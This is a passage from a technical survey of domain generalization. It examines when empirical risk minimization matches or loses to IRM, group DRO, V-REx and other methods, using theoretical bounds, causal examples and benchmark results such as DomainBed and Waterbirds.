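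The dependence on $\gamma$ is harder to avoid. The term $\gamma$ measures how different the inputs look, whether or not the difference affects the predictions, and nobody can estimate it without data from the test domain. Albuquerque and colleagues train a network to make the training domains hard to tell apart, which reduces $\epsilon$ but need not bring an unseen domain closer. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) still bases its own bound on the distance to the nearest mixture.

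## ERM when domains are random draws or causal interventions

The definitions so far describe where a test domain lies relative to the training domains, but one can instead model how domains are generated. If new domains are random draws from the same population as the training domains, ERM learns about as fast as any method that produces a single predictor. If an intervention can change some features arbitrarily, ERM can do worse than guessing, although the methods designed for that case often fail too.

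### Domains as random draws

Blanchard and colleagues introduced domain generalization in 2011 with a medical application, the automatic sorting of cells measured by flow cytometry. In their set-up, the $n$ training domains are independent draws from a population of domains, and each supplies $m$ examples. The test domain is one more draw, and the aim is a low average-case risk:

$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[R_P(f)\big].$$

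It doesn't matter here whether the new domain lies between the training domains or beyond them, and both happen often. For example, if the domains are hospitals, the average patient age at a new hospital falls outside the range of the averages at four training hospitals two times in five.

For a fixed predictor, the average training loss is an unbiased estimate of $R(f)$ when every domain supplies the same amount of data. ERM minimizes this estimate, so the question is how far the estimate can be off. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, answer it for losses between 0 and 1 whose slope is at most 1. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, every predictor $f$ in the chosen class satisfies

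$$R(f)\le\hat R(f)+2C_{mn}+2C_n+3s_{mn}+3s_n,$$

where $\hat R(f)$ is the average training loss and $s_k=\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2k)}$ allows for chance in a sample of size $k$. The *Rademacher complexity* $C_k$ measures how well the losses of predictors in the class can match $k$ random signs. For typical classes it shrinks like $1/\sqrt k$. A similar bound limits ERM's *excess risk*, the amount by which its expected risk exceeds that of the best predictor in the class. The excess shrinks like

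$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{mn}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}.$$

The two terms correspond to two sources of error. One comes from estimating the $n$ training domains from a finite number of examples, and it depends on the total number of examples, $mn$. The other comes from estimating the population of domains from the $n$ training domains, where each domain counts as a single draw however many examples it supplies.

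The guessing game shows the effect exactly. Suppose the domains' means vary with variance 1 around an unknown population mean, and the numbers within each domain also have variance 1. ERM guesses the overall average, and its expected excess risk is

$$\frac1n+\frac1{mn}.$$

With 10,000 numbers from each of 4 domains, the excess is 0.250025. Collecting ten times as many numbers from the same domains barely changes it, but spreading the original 40,000 numbers over 100 domains would lower it to about 0.01. The excess shrinks like $1/n$ rather than $1/\sqrt n$ because squared loss is strongly convex. If all the distributions are normal, no other method has a better worst-case guarantee over the possible population means.

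The bound is too loose to use with only a few domains. At $\delta=0.05$ and $n=4$, the last term alone is about 2, while the risk cannot exceed 1. That term falls below 0.1 only at about 1,660 domains. The bound is more useful as a reason to regularize more strongly when the model must do well on new domains, since a complex model can overfit both the training domains and the training examples. Li and colleagues tested this with linear classifiers on six image datasets. The best regularization for a held-out domain was always stronger than the best for new images from the training domains.

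### From the average domain to most domains

A low average risk still allows a few domains to go very badly. Li and colleagues therefore convert their bound into one that holds for most domains. They use Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can exceed its mean by a given amount. A randomly drawn domain $P$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\kappa$,

$$R_P(f)\le R(f)+\sqrt{\frac{1-\kappa}{\kappa}\,\mathrm{Var}_P\big[R_P(f)\big]}.$$

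When the loss lies between 0 and 1, the variance is at most $R(f)$, so any upper bound $A$ on the average risk gives the limit $A+\sqrt{A(1-\kappa)/\kappa}$ for a single new domain.

This conversion gives a loose bound. If the average error rate is at most 2%, it guarantees only that the error rate is below about 44% on at least 90% of domains. The simpler Markov inequality gives $A/\kappa$, which is 20% here, and is tighter whenever either limit is below 100%. Cantelli's inequality helps only if the variance is known to be much smaller than the average risk. A predictor with the same risk on every domain has zero variance, so its average risk equals its worst-case risk. V-REx is designed to approach this by penalizing the variance of the risk across the training domains, but Li and colleagues caution that a small variance there does not guarantee a small variance across the population of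 domains.

They also suggest that any strategy that works for the average case should work for the worst case, because the worst-case bound rises with the average-case bound. Although the bounds rise together, the risks themselves may not. In the earlier example where one domain in ten reverses the colours of Colored MNIST, the colour rule has a lower average error than the shape rule but a far higher worst-case error.

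### Lower bounds for every method

An upper bound for ERM leaves open whether other methods do better. In a later version of the same paper, *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*, Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues (2022) add lower bounds on the excess risk that every method must incur on some population of domains. They assume covariate shift, so only the distribution of inputs changes from one domain to the next. The lower bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt{mn}+1/\sqrt n$, the same rate as the upper bound for ERM, so no method can improve on ERM's rate for all such populations.

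The proof combines two extreme populations. In one, all domains are identical, so the learner faces an ordinary problem with $mn$ examples. In the other, each domain consists of a single example repeated. A learner with 10,000 examples from each of 4 such domains has seen only 4 different examples, so it cannot do better than an ordinary learner with a sample of 4.

As with the regret bounds for mixtures, the upper and lower bounds match only in their rates. The proof also drops a factor of one half when it rewrites the error rate. With that factor restored, and for a class whose complexity is proportional to $1/\sqrt k$, the upper bound is about 19 times the lower one. Another method could therefore be considerably better than ERM at every sample size.

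The later version has a more serious error in its high-probability upper bound, which omits $3s_n$, the term that accounts for chance in which domains are sampled. If the class contains only one predictor, its complexity is zero, and the bound would imply that unlimited data from one domain is enough to limit the predictor's average risk over all domains. This is false if, for example, the predictor is always right in half of the domains and always wrong in the others. The bounds on expected excess risk do not have this problem.

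In *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) repeat the faulty bound and criticize the theory for not separating the effects of sampling examples from those of sampling domains. The original version by Li and colleagues does separate them. The new paper adds a term for the sampling of domains that depends on the curvature of the feature space and on how far the domains' feature distributions are from their average.

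Gouk and colleagues also consider two restrictions on how much domains can differ. The first limits the distance between any two domains to $\sigma$. ERM's excess risk is then at most $\sigma$ plus a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{mn}$. This bound helps when there are few training domains. It can apply when domains are mixtures of known groups. For example, if hospitals differ only in their share of old patients, and that share is always between 20% and 40%, then $\sigma$ is at most 0.2.

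The second restriction is that no example may be more than $\rho$ times as likely in one domain as in another. A classifier that errs on 1% of examples in one domain then errs on at most $\rho$% in any other. If some rule in the class makes no errors, enough data from a single domain lets ERM do well in all of them. Cows on sand violate the restriction if they appear in one country but never in another. In both settings, the lower bounds again show that no method can have a much better rate than ERM.

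Excess risk, like regret, compares a learner with the best single predictor. A method can still beat ERM by a wide margin if it makes correct assumptions about how domains differ, or if it predicts from more than the input.

### Features that an intervention can change

Causal models supply assumptions of this kind. They separate the features whose relation to the label stays fixed from those that an intervention can alter. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, use a simple version. The label $y$ is 1 or −1, and it determines the distributions of two groups of hidden features:

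$$z_c\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2I),\qquad z_e\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2I).$$

The *invariant features* $z_c$ have the same parameters in every domain. The *environmental features* $z_e$ have a mean $\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$ that vary by domain. The learner sees an input $x=g(z_c,z_e)$, where $g$ is a fixed function that loses no information. The goal is to minimize the worst-case risk over new domains, which can have any $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e^2$. The best predictor by this measure uses only the invariant features.

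When $g$ is linear, IRM needs more than $d_e$ training domains, where $d_e$ is the number of environmental features. Every non-trivial solution that satisfies IRM's constraint then ignores those features, apart from degenerate cases. If there are $d_e$ domains or fewer and the means are linearly independent, some solution that uses environmental features also satisfies the constraint and has a lower training risk than the invariant predictor, so IRM fails to select the invariant predictor.

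A sum of environmental features can look invariant even if each feature is unreliable by itself. Suppose the data have one invariant feature with mean $y$ and two environmental features, all with variance 1. The environmental means are $(2y,0)$ in the first training domain and $(0,2y)$ in the second. The sum of the environmental features has mean $2y$ and variance 2 in both domains. The best predictor based on this sum is therefore the same in both, so IRM treats the sum as invariant.

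ERM trained on equal amounts of data and IRM both predict the sign of the sum of all three features. This rule is wrong 4% of the time in training and 72% of the time in a domain with environmental means of $(-2y,0)$. The invariant feature alone gives an error rate of 16% in every domain.

If training also includes the reversed domain, no combination of the environmental features behaves the same way in all three domains, so IRM relies on the invariant feature. ERM still gives weight to the second environmental feature, because that feature predicts the label in one domain and is only noise in the others. IRM therefore has an advantage over ERM when there are enough domains, but Rosenfeld and colleagues expect problems such as image classification to have far fewer domains than environmental features.

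### Why non-linear IRM can behave like ERM

If $g$ can be any non-linear function, the number of training domains is no longer a useful criterion. Rosenfeld and colleagues place a ball around each training domain's typical environmental features and construct a predictor that behaves differently inside and outside the balls. Inside them it uses only the invariant features, and outside them it uses all the features, as ERM does.

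In high dimensions, almost all training examples fall inside the balls. With 1,000 environmental features and one choice of radius, the bound on the fraction that falls outside is $e^{-125}$. The predictor therefore agrees with the invariant one on nearly all the training data, and its IRM penalty is close to zero. A test domain whose environmental mean is far enough from the training means falls almost entirely outside the balls, so the predictor behaves like ERM in the domains that IRM was meant to handle. If the environmental features reverse strongly enough, its error rate can exceed 97%.

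This result shows that IRM's objective cannot rule out a bad predictor, but not that training a network with IRM would find this one. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* also points out that the construction depends on environments that barely overlap, which allows the predictor to memorize the training domains. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM generalizes only if the training domains roughly cover the possible ones, in which case ERM or group DRO should do just as well. They therefore see no general advantage of IRM over ERM, but they don't conclude that ERM handles such shifts well.

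### A method that succeeds where ERM fails

Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, prove that another method can succeed with few domains. They keep the linear model but let the covariances of the environmental features vary randomly across domains. Each test domain is a copy of a training domain with the environmental means reversed.

ERM fails in this model whenever it is accurate enough in training. Suppose the invariant features alone allow an error rate of 16%, as in the example above. A linear classifier that is at least 97.7% accurate in every training domain must then get at least half of its average margin from the environmental features. Reversing these features cancels or outweighs the contribution of the invariant ones, so the error rate in every reversed domain is at least 50%. Chen and colleagues argue that ERM would normally reach this accuracy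 when environmental features greatly outnumber invariant ones and there are no more domains than environmental features. They also prove that, in that case, a classifier that uses only environmental features can still satisfy IRM's constraint.

Their method looks for features whose covariance, given the label, is the same in several domains:

1. Split the training domains into small groups.
2. Find the largest set of feature combinations whose covariances match across the first group, and discard the rest.
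3. Repeat with the next group, starting from the combinations that remain.
4. When only as many combinations remain as there are invariant features, train an ordinary classifier on them.

An environmental combination may match by chance in one group but is unlikely to match again in a new one. Each round removes at least about half of the remaining environmental dimensions, so the number of rounds grows only logarithmically with the number of environmental dimensions. The number of domains needed per round also grows at most logarithmically. In simulations with 3 invariant and 32 environmental features, the method had the highest test accuracy for the same number of domains.

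The guarantee relies heavily on the assumption that the covariances are random. Chen and colleagues note that a simpler but very brittle algorithm would need only a constant number of domains under the same assumption. The method must also be given the number of invariant features. Its unsupervised steps would not have found features that predict the label in a version of the digit task with added noise, so Chen and colleagues tested variants of an existing matching method on that task instead.

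In these linear models, ERM has access to the invariant features but fails to weight the features properly. Something similar may happen in neural networks. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, trained networks with ERM, froze everything but the last layer, and retrained that layer with data from the test domain included. This usually worked about as well as training the whole network on all the domains, which suggests ERM had already learned most of the features it needed.

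Their own method standardizes the features separately in each domain, then fits a linear classifier. They prove that this method is minimax-optimal when test domains can differ freely in the directions along which the training domains vary, but only to a limited extent in new directions.

### When IRM does worse than ERM

IRM can do worse than ERM even when there are enough training domains to identify the invariant rule. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* gives an example with the two-bit version of Colored MNIST. The shape now matches the label 90% of the time in every domain, while the colour matches it 80% and 75% of the time in training and 10% at test time. Labels are 1 and −1, and the loss is half the squared error:

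| Predictor | Colour matches 80% | Colour matches 75% | Test: colour matches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, practical linear form | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| IRM, original form | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Always 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The original form of IRM finds the invariant rule but is very hard to compute. The practical form only checks whether multiplying all the predictions by a constant would lower the loss in some domain. Some predictors that use colour pass this check in every domain, and one of them has a lower training loss than the invariant rule.

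Additional training domains of the same kind do not help. For a fixed predictor, the quantity being checked varies linearly with how often the colour matches the label, so if it is zero at two rates, it is zero at every rate.

The three learned predictors all follow the shape and are wrong 10% of the time, so they differ only in confidence. In neural networks trained on an image version of this task, the practical form of IRM had about the same test loss as ERM, so IRM showed neither its earlier disadvantage nor its expected benefit.

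Small estimation errors can also make the exactly constrained linear form fail. In another example with three training domains, changing the match rates by half a percentage point or less made it choose "always 0". A softer penalty can work despite such errors, but its strength has to suit the amount of data.

The paper also gives conditions under which invariance found in training extends to unseen domains. Suppose a few parameters determine each domain, and there are finitely many possible inputs and labels. If the probability of each example is an analytic function of the parameters, meaning that its values on any small interval determine it everywhere, almost any two training domains are enough to identify the representations invariant in the original sense. If the probabilities are merely continuous, even infinitely many training domains may not be enough, because the pattern can change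 outside the training range.

### When a cause is missing

A predictor that uses only causes of the outcome can lose to ERM if the data omit some of those causes. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, use this example:

$$Y=C_1+C_2+u,\qquad X=C_1-C_2+v,$$

where the causes $C_1$ and $C_2$ and the noise terms $u$ and $v$ are independent and have mean 0 and variance 1. The learner observes $C_2$ and $X$, but not $C_1$. Although $X$ does not cause $Y$, it carries information about the missing cause.

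The causal-only rule predicts $Y$ as $C_2$. Trained on plenty of data from this model, ERM predicts $1.5\,C_2+0.5\,X$. Their expected squared errors under different changes are:

| Change at test time | Causal-only rule | ERM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| Mean of $C_1$ rises by 4 | 18 | 5.5 |
| Noise with standard deviation 4 added to $X$ | 2 | 5.5 |
| Mean of $X$ rises by 4 through a direct intervention | 2 | 5.5 |

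ERM predicts much better than causal-only rules when the hidden cause moves far outside its training range, because $X$ moves with it, but worse when something disturbs $X$ directly. Causal-only rules have the best worst-case guarantee against a rich enough set of interventions if the data include every cause. If a cause is missing, the relation between $Y$ and the observed causes can change from one domain to the next.

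Zuo and Wang propose choosing the inputs separately for each domain, based on its unlabelled data. For instance, added noise raises the variance of $X$ from 3 to 19, which is a sign that $X$ has become unreliable. Their method learns such signs from training domains in which some shifts disturb $X$ and others do not. It outperformed fixed choices of inputs in simulations and two applications, though only slightly in the one that predicted income from census data.

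Unlabelled data cannot always show which predictor is better. In the second and fourth rows of the table, the only change in the observed inputs is that the mean of $X$ rises by 4, yet ERM is much better in one case and much worse in the other. Zuo and Wang prove that no summary of the inputs is sufficient for choosing a predictor when two shifts look alike but have different best predictors.

### When the right label depends on the domain

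The goal in the causal models above is still one predictor that works well in every domain, but sometimes none exists. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) study *posterior drift*, where the best label for the same input changes substantially from domain to domain. This is common when people label text, because the same sentence may offend one reader but not another.

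They compare ordinary ERM on pooled data, which learns a rule $f(x)$, with *domain-informed ERM*, which learns a rule $f(x,m)$. The metadata $m$ can be any known facts about the domain. If each annotator is a domain, $m$ might be the annotator's age and region. The learner also needs $m$ for the test domain, but it doesn't need labels from that domain.

Suppose there are two equally common types of annotator, A and B, who label sentences as positive or negative. On 60% of sentences, both types give the same usual answer, with a probability of 90%. On the other 40%, A gives one answer 90% of the time and B gives the opposite answer 90% of the time. The best achievable error rates are:

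| What the rule knows about the annotator | Agreed sentences | Contested sentences | All sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 50% | 26% |
| A profile that indicates the right type 75% of the time | 10% | 30% | 18% |
| The type | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In the middle row, if a profile points to A, the probability of A's usual answer to a contested sentence is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%.

As the number of annotators grows, pooled ERM's excess risk over the best single rule goes to zero, as the theory of random draws predicts. More data cannot bring its error below 26%, however, because the best single rule is also wrong 26% of the time.

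Zhu and colleagues prove a general lower bound on the gain from metadata. Let $\gamma$ be the smallest gap between the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely labels, given the input and the metadata. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that two independently drawn values of the metadata lead to different best labels for the same random input. The best domain-informed rule then has an error rate lower than that of the best pooled rule by at least

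$$\frac{\gamma\epsilon}{2}.$$

When the metadata reveal the annotator's type, $\gamma=0.9-0.1=0.8$ and $\epsilon=0.4\times0.5=0.2$. The guaranteed gain is 8 percentage points, and the actual gain is 16. The guarantee is close to exact when one type is rare.

If the same rule gives the best label in every domain, metadata cannot lower the best achievable error rate. Metadata may still help a small model by making up for information the model fails to extract from the input. Zhu and colleagues consider most image benchmarks to have such a shared rule, which helps explain why pooled ERM is hard to beat on them.

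In their text experiments, adding annotators' demographic profiles raised accuracy from 49.1% to 90.5% on a dataset where about 40% of the sentiment labels conflict. That gain is surprisingly large for demographic facts. A detailed profile can identify a person, so part of the gain could come from the model memorizing individual annotators' habits if any of them appear in both training and test data. When the model predicted star ratings by reviewers absent from the training data, giving it 20 other reviews by the same person raised accuracy only from 72.2% to 73.4%.

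The original formulation by Blanchard and colleagues already included this kind of information. Their predictor used both the input and the distribution of inputs in the test domain, which a learner can estimate from unlabelled examples. Most later work dropped the distribution and used only the input.

In the original Colored MNIST, a learner could detect from the inputs alone that the relation between colour and label reverses in the test domain. Shape and colour suggest the same label in 65% of the pictures in one training domain and 70% in the other, but only 30% in the test domain. Because shape suggests the correct label 75% of the time in every domain, the rate at which colour matches the label is twice the rate at which shape and colour agree, minus 50 percentage points, or 10% in the test domain. A learner that knew this relation could use the colours in reverse and be wrong only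 10% of the time, without seeing any test labels. With two training domains, however, it has only two points to learn the relation from, and it would have to assume that a straight line through them continues far beyond both.

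## What benchmark comparisons show

Theory cannot settle how often real domains conflict badly enough for another method to outperform ERM. Much of the experimental evidence comes from DomainBed, the suite of seven image datasets that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz assembled in 2020 to compare ERM with eight other methods. Researchers were still building on it in 2026.

### DomainBed

Two of the datasets, Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, are synthetic. In PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet, the domains are mostly picture styles, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. The domains of VLCS are four older photo collections, and those of Terra Incognita are camera-trap locations. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each domain in turn, trained on the others and averaged the accuracies.

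Every method has settings, such as the learning rate or the strength of a penalty, and it is not obvious how to choose them without data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random settings per method and compared three ways of choosing among them. They repeated the whole study three times, which meant training 45,900 networks. The average accuracies over the seven datasets were:

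| Data for choosing the settings | ERM | Group DRO | IRM | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New examples from the training domains | 67.0% | 65.5% | 66.0% | 67.2% (CORAL) |
| Each training domain, held out in turn | 63.8% | 61.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% (MMD) |
| Examples from the test domain | 68.9% | 68.4% | 69.2% | 69.4% (MMD) |

CORAL and MMD train the network to learn features whose distribution is similar in every training domain. Their leads over ERM are all below one percentage point. Group DRO and IRM trail ERM in the first row mainly because of DomainNet, where they score 34% and 36% against ERM's 41%. On the other six datasets, ERM averages 71.3%, IRM 71.1% and group DRO 70.9%.

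ERM also beat the best published results on four of the datasets, by 0.8 to 2.0 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, careful tuning and stronger data augmentation (random crops and colour changes). They acknowledge that some rival methods might improve as much with the same changes.

These results count against the claim that any of the eight methods in the comparison extrapolates better than ERM, but they do not show that ERM extrapolates well. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask whether ERM is as good as it gets or "simply as bad as every other alternative".

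### The 52% on Colored MNIST

When the settings depend only on new examples from the training domains, all nine methods score between 51.5% and 52.0% on Colored MNIST. This looks like random guessing, but it is an average of two good results and one terrible one. Pooling the two training domains equally gives:

| Colour agrees with label in held-out domain | Average agreement in training | Better guide in training | Its accuracy on held-out domain |
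|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45% | shape | 75% |
| 80% | 50% | shape | 75% |
| 10% | 85% | colour | 10% |

The last column averages 53%. Networks classify by shape slightly less accurately than an ideal rule, at about 73% on grey pictures, which lowers the average to 52%. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports the same pattern, with accuracy high on the first two domains and poor on the reversed one.

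The 80% domain lies between the other two, so testing on the 90% or 10% domain requires extrapolation. ERM extrapolates well to the 90% domain but very badly to the 10% domain. It succeeds on the 90% domain because the training data then includes the 10% domain, where the colour correlation is reversed. Including it makes colour useless on average.

The other methods could in principle avoid relying on colour when the reversed domain is missing, but choosing their settings on the 80% and 90% domains favours models that use colour.

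Choosing settings by holding out each training domain in turn lowers ERM's accuracy on Colored MNIST to 34.2%. This is probably because a network trained on the 80% domain alone does very badly on the reversed domain, and vice versa, so the procedure selects settings under which the network learns almost nothing and is right half the time. Accuracies of 50%, 50% and 10% on the three test domains would average 37%, close to the observed figure. ERM's overall average falls 3.2 points between the first two rows of the DomainBed table, and Colored MNIST accounts for about 2.5 of them.

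With settings chosen on the test domain, IRM reaches 70.2% on Colored MNIST and ERM reaches 58.5%. IRM's small overall lead over ERM in the last row comes entirely from this dataset. Without it, ERM would average 70.7% and IRM 69.0%, and MMD's lead would disappear too.

The large lead of V-REx over ERM on Colored MNIST, reported earlier, also depended on tuning on the test domain. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* also gives results for four DomainBed datasets, with settings chosen on the training domains:

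| Method | Colored MNIST | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.0% | 77.4% | 85.7% | 67.5% |
| V-REx | 52.1% | 77.9% | 85.8% | 66.7% |
| IRM | 51.8% | 78.1% | 84.4% | 66.6% |

ERM and V-REx both average about 70.6%.

### Better training instead of a new objective

The largest gains on DomainBed since then have come from training networks better, with or without a new objective. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023), in *ERM++*, keep the ERM objective, with equal numbers of examples from each domain, and change the rest of the procedure:

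- They train until accuracy on new examples from the training domains stops improving, then retrain on all the data, including those examples.
- They start from stronger pretrained networks.
- They train the new final layer first, so that its large early errors do not damage the pretrained features.
- They average the network's weights over the course of training.

On the five datasets other than the MNIST variants, this raised ERM's average from 64.2% to 68.9% with ResNet-50, a standard network. The best earlier combination of methods had reached 68.1%. With a vision transformer, the average rose from 61.1% to 78.6%, matching a method that also updates the network on test data.

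Part of ERM++'s gain comes from the pretrained networks it starts from, so the comparison with earlier methods is uneven. A fairer test is to add another method to ERM++. MIRO, which keeps the network's features close to the pretrained ones, improved ordinary ERM by 1.7 points but ERM++ by only 0.5.

Pretraining also makes it less clear which domains are unseen. Teterwak and colleagues point out that a network may be pretrained on photographs, then trained on sketches, and then tested on photographs. It can do well on that test just by retaining what it learned in pretraining, even though photographs are outside the benchmark's training domains.

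In *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk*, Sener and Koltun (2023) suggest why penalties so rarely help. They compared CORAL with ERM on nine problems in WILDS, a benchmark of real distribution shifts. CORAL had a smaller gap in accuracy between familiar and new domains on seven of the nine, but ERM was more accurate on new domains, also on seven. CORAL's smaller gap did not make up for the accuracy it lost on familiar domains.

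Their remedy is to reduce the penalty only in ways that still let training minimize the average loss. They report that this improves CORAL, V-REx and a third method. They acknowledge that the remedy makes no sense when familiar and new domains conflict, as in Colored MNIST.

Penalties can also have their intended effect on the training domains without helping in new ones. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* finds that many methods produce features with similar distributions across the training domains, but not across unseen domains.

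### New blends of known groups

The other half of the belief, that ERM interpolates well, needs a different kind of test. Since the worst mixture of known groups is always a single group, Sagawa and colleagues measured accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. In CelebA, the task is to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and words such as "never" can misleadingly suggest contradiction.

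| Accuracy on the worst group | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, ordinary training | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, ordinary training | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| ERM, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |
| ERM, best settings | 63.7% | 47.8% | 66.4% |
| ERM with equal group weights, best settings | 88.0% | 83.3% | 64.8% |
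| Group DRO, best settings | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |

ERM interpolates badly on these benchmarks when judged by its worst group. With the best settings, it correctly classifies 94.9% of CelebA pictures overall, but fewer than half of those in the group where it does worst. The smallest group makes up only about 1% of each training set, so the earlier bound on ERM's worst risk is of no use.

With ordinary training, group DRO did no better than ERM on CelebA and hardly better on MultiNLI. The networks classified almost every training example correctly, including those in the smallest groups. When every training loss is close to zero, the average loss and the highest group loss are both near their minimum, so the two objectives barely differ. The networks failed on new examples from the rare groups despite their low training losses.

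Stopping early, or adding a strong penalty on large weights, prevents the network from fitting every training example. The training objective then determines where accuracy is lost. With ERM, the loss falls on the rare groups. Group DRO keeps accuracy on those groups higher, but lowers average accuracy by one to four points.

Even with a strong penalty, training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 15.4 points for the smallest Waterbirds group and by 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of each group with $n_g$ examples, so that training gives small groups more weight. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

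Strong regularization did not help ordinary ERM match group DRO, contrary to Rosenfeld and colleagues' reading of these experiments. A strong penalty lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 21.3%. ERM with equal group weights comes close to group DRO on the two image datasets, but not on MultiNLI. When losses are not convex, there may be no weights that let ERM match group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues give an example in which the lowest achievable worst-case loss is 0.6, but minimizing any weighted average of the losses gives a worst-case loss of 1.

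### Why weights can stop mattering

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove that the choice of weights has almost no effect on some large models if training continues long enough. They consider any method that assigns weights to the examples at each step and reduces the weighted loss. This covers ERM, fixed reweighting and group DRO. For a linear model with parameters $\theta$ and squared loss, one step of gradient descent is

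$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}-\eta\sum_i q_i^{(t)}\big(\theta^{(t)}\cdot x_i-y_i\big)\,x_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $q_i^{(t)}$ the current weight on example $i$.

Each step adds some combination of the training inputs $x_i$ to the parameters. If the inputs are linearly independent, which requires at least as many parameters as examples, exactly one of the parameter vectors reachable in this way fits every label. So if the training error goes to zero, all methods that start from the same point reach the same parameters, and the weights affect only the path they take to get there.

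Zhai and colleagues checked this with a 784-parameter model trained on six handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, reweighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. The argument doesn't depend on the sign of the weights, so it also applies to MM-REx and V-REx whenever training drives every loss to zero.

The paper extends the result in three ways:

- For very wide neural networks with squared loss, the predictions of a reweighted network approach ERM's as the width grows.
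- For linear classifiers with logistic loss, the parameters grow without limit, but their direction approaches that of the classifier with the widest margin between the classes, again whatever the weights.
- Adding a penalty on the distance from the starting parameters makes little difference unless it keeps the training loss up. With squared loss, if the final training loss is below $\epsilon$, a very wide network's predictions differ from those of ERM without a penalty by at most an amount of order $\sqrt\epsilon$.

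This explains much, but not all, of the pattern in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. On Waterbirds, group DRO beat ERM by 17 points with ordinary training, even though both classified every training example correctly. Real networks are not infinitely wide, and perfect training accuracy does not mean zero loss. The theorems also do not cover early stopping, which worked well in those experiments. Zhai and colleagues reply that reweighting methods have shown no significant advantage over ERM in real applications, even with early stopping.

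### When a source changes its mix of labels

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) shows ERM failing on text under *provenance shift*, in which the share of positive labels from each data source changes after training. For example, a hospital might first supply clinical notes selected for mentions of drug abuse and later supply all its notes. A network that recognizes the hospital's style will then predict drug abuse too often.

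Tan and colleagues paired sources and built training data in which 20% of the texts from one source and 80% of the texts from the other were positive. They swapped these shares in the test data. If each combination of source and label is a group, two of the four groups grow from 10% of the data to 40%, and the other two shrink from 40% to 10%. The test distribution is therefore a mixture of groups that all appear in training.

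| Worst-group accuracy after the swap | Drug abuse | Mortality | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83% | 37% | 51% | 57% |
| Group DRO | 84% | 36% | 50% | 57% |
| IRM | 85% | 40% | 51% | 59% |
| ERM, rare combinations repeated | 87% | 47% | 58% | 64% |
| ERM, common combinations thinned out | 87% | 47% | 61% | 65% |

ERM still failed when training was stopped at the point that gave the best result on the swapped data. Accuracy before the swap was also a poor predictor of accuracy afterwards, and results varied widely between runs with different random seeds.

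The most effective remedy was to remove the link between source and label from the training data and then apply ordinary ERM. This supports the earlier conclusion that ERM's weakness on mixtures comes largely from the proportions of its training data. The improvement from repeating rare examples does not contradict Zhai and colleagues, whose theorems apply only after training has driven the loss close to zero. Removing some examples of the common combinations differs from reweighting because it changes which examples the network sees.

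The experiments have only two sources and two labels, and the link between them is strong and runs in one direction. Every combination occurs in training, so the remedy has plenty of examples to use. It could not supply a combination that was missing from training.

### Do the benchmarks test extrapolation?

ERM's good results on DomainBed could mean that it generalizes to new domains, or that the benchmark lacks the kinds of shift that make it fail. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou et al., 2025) argues for the second explanation. On many popular benchmarks, models with higher accuracy in the training domains also have higher accuracy in the test domain, a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. Misleading features should break this pattern, because relying on them raises accuracy in the training domains but lowers it in the test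 domain. The paper concludes that the benchmarks lack the harmful shifts they are supposed to contain.

A milder version of Colored MNIST shows how this can happen. Suppose the colour agreed with the label 78% of the time in the test domain instead of 10%. The colour rule would score 85% in training and 78% in the test, while the shape rule would score 75% in both. ERM would beat a method that learned the shape rule, and accuracy would be "on the line", even though ERM relied on the feature that the benchmark was meant to penalize. The colour rule does worse than the shape rule in the test only when the agreement falls below 75%.

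*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives a similar condition in general form. For a test to be useful, the misleading correlations must reverse, or at least become much weaker relative to the noise.

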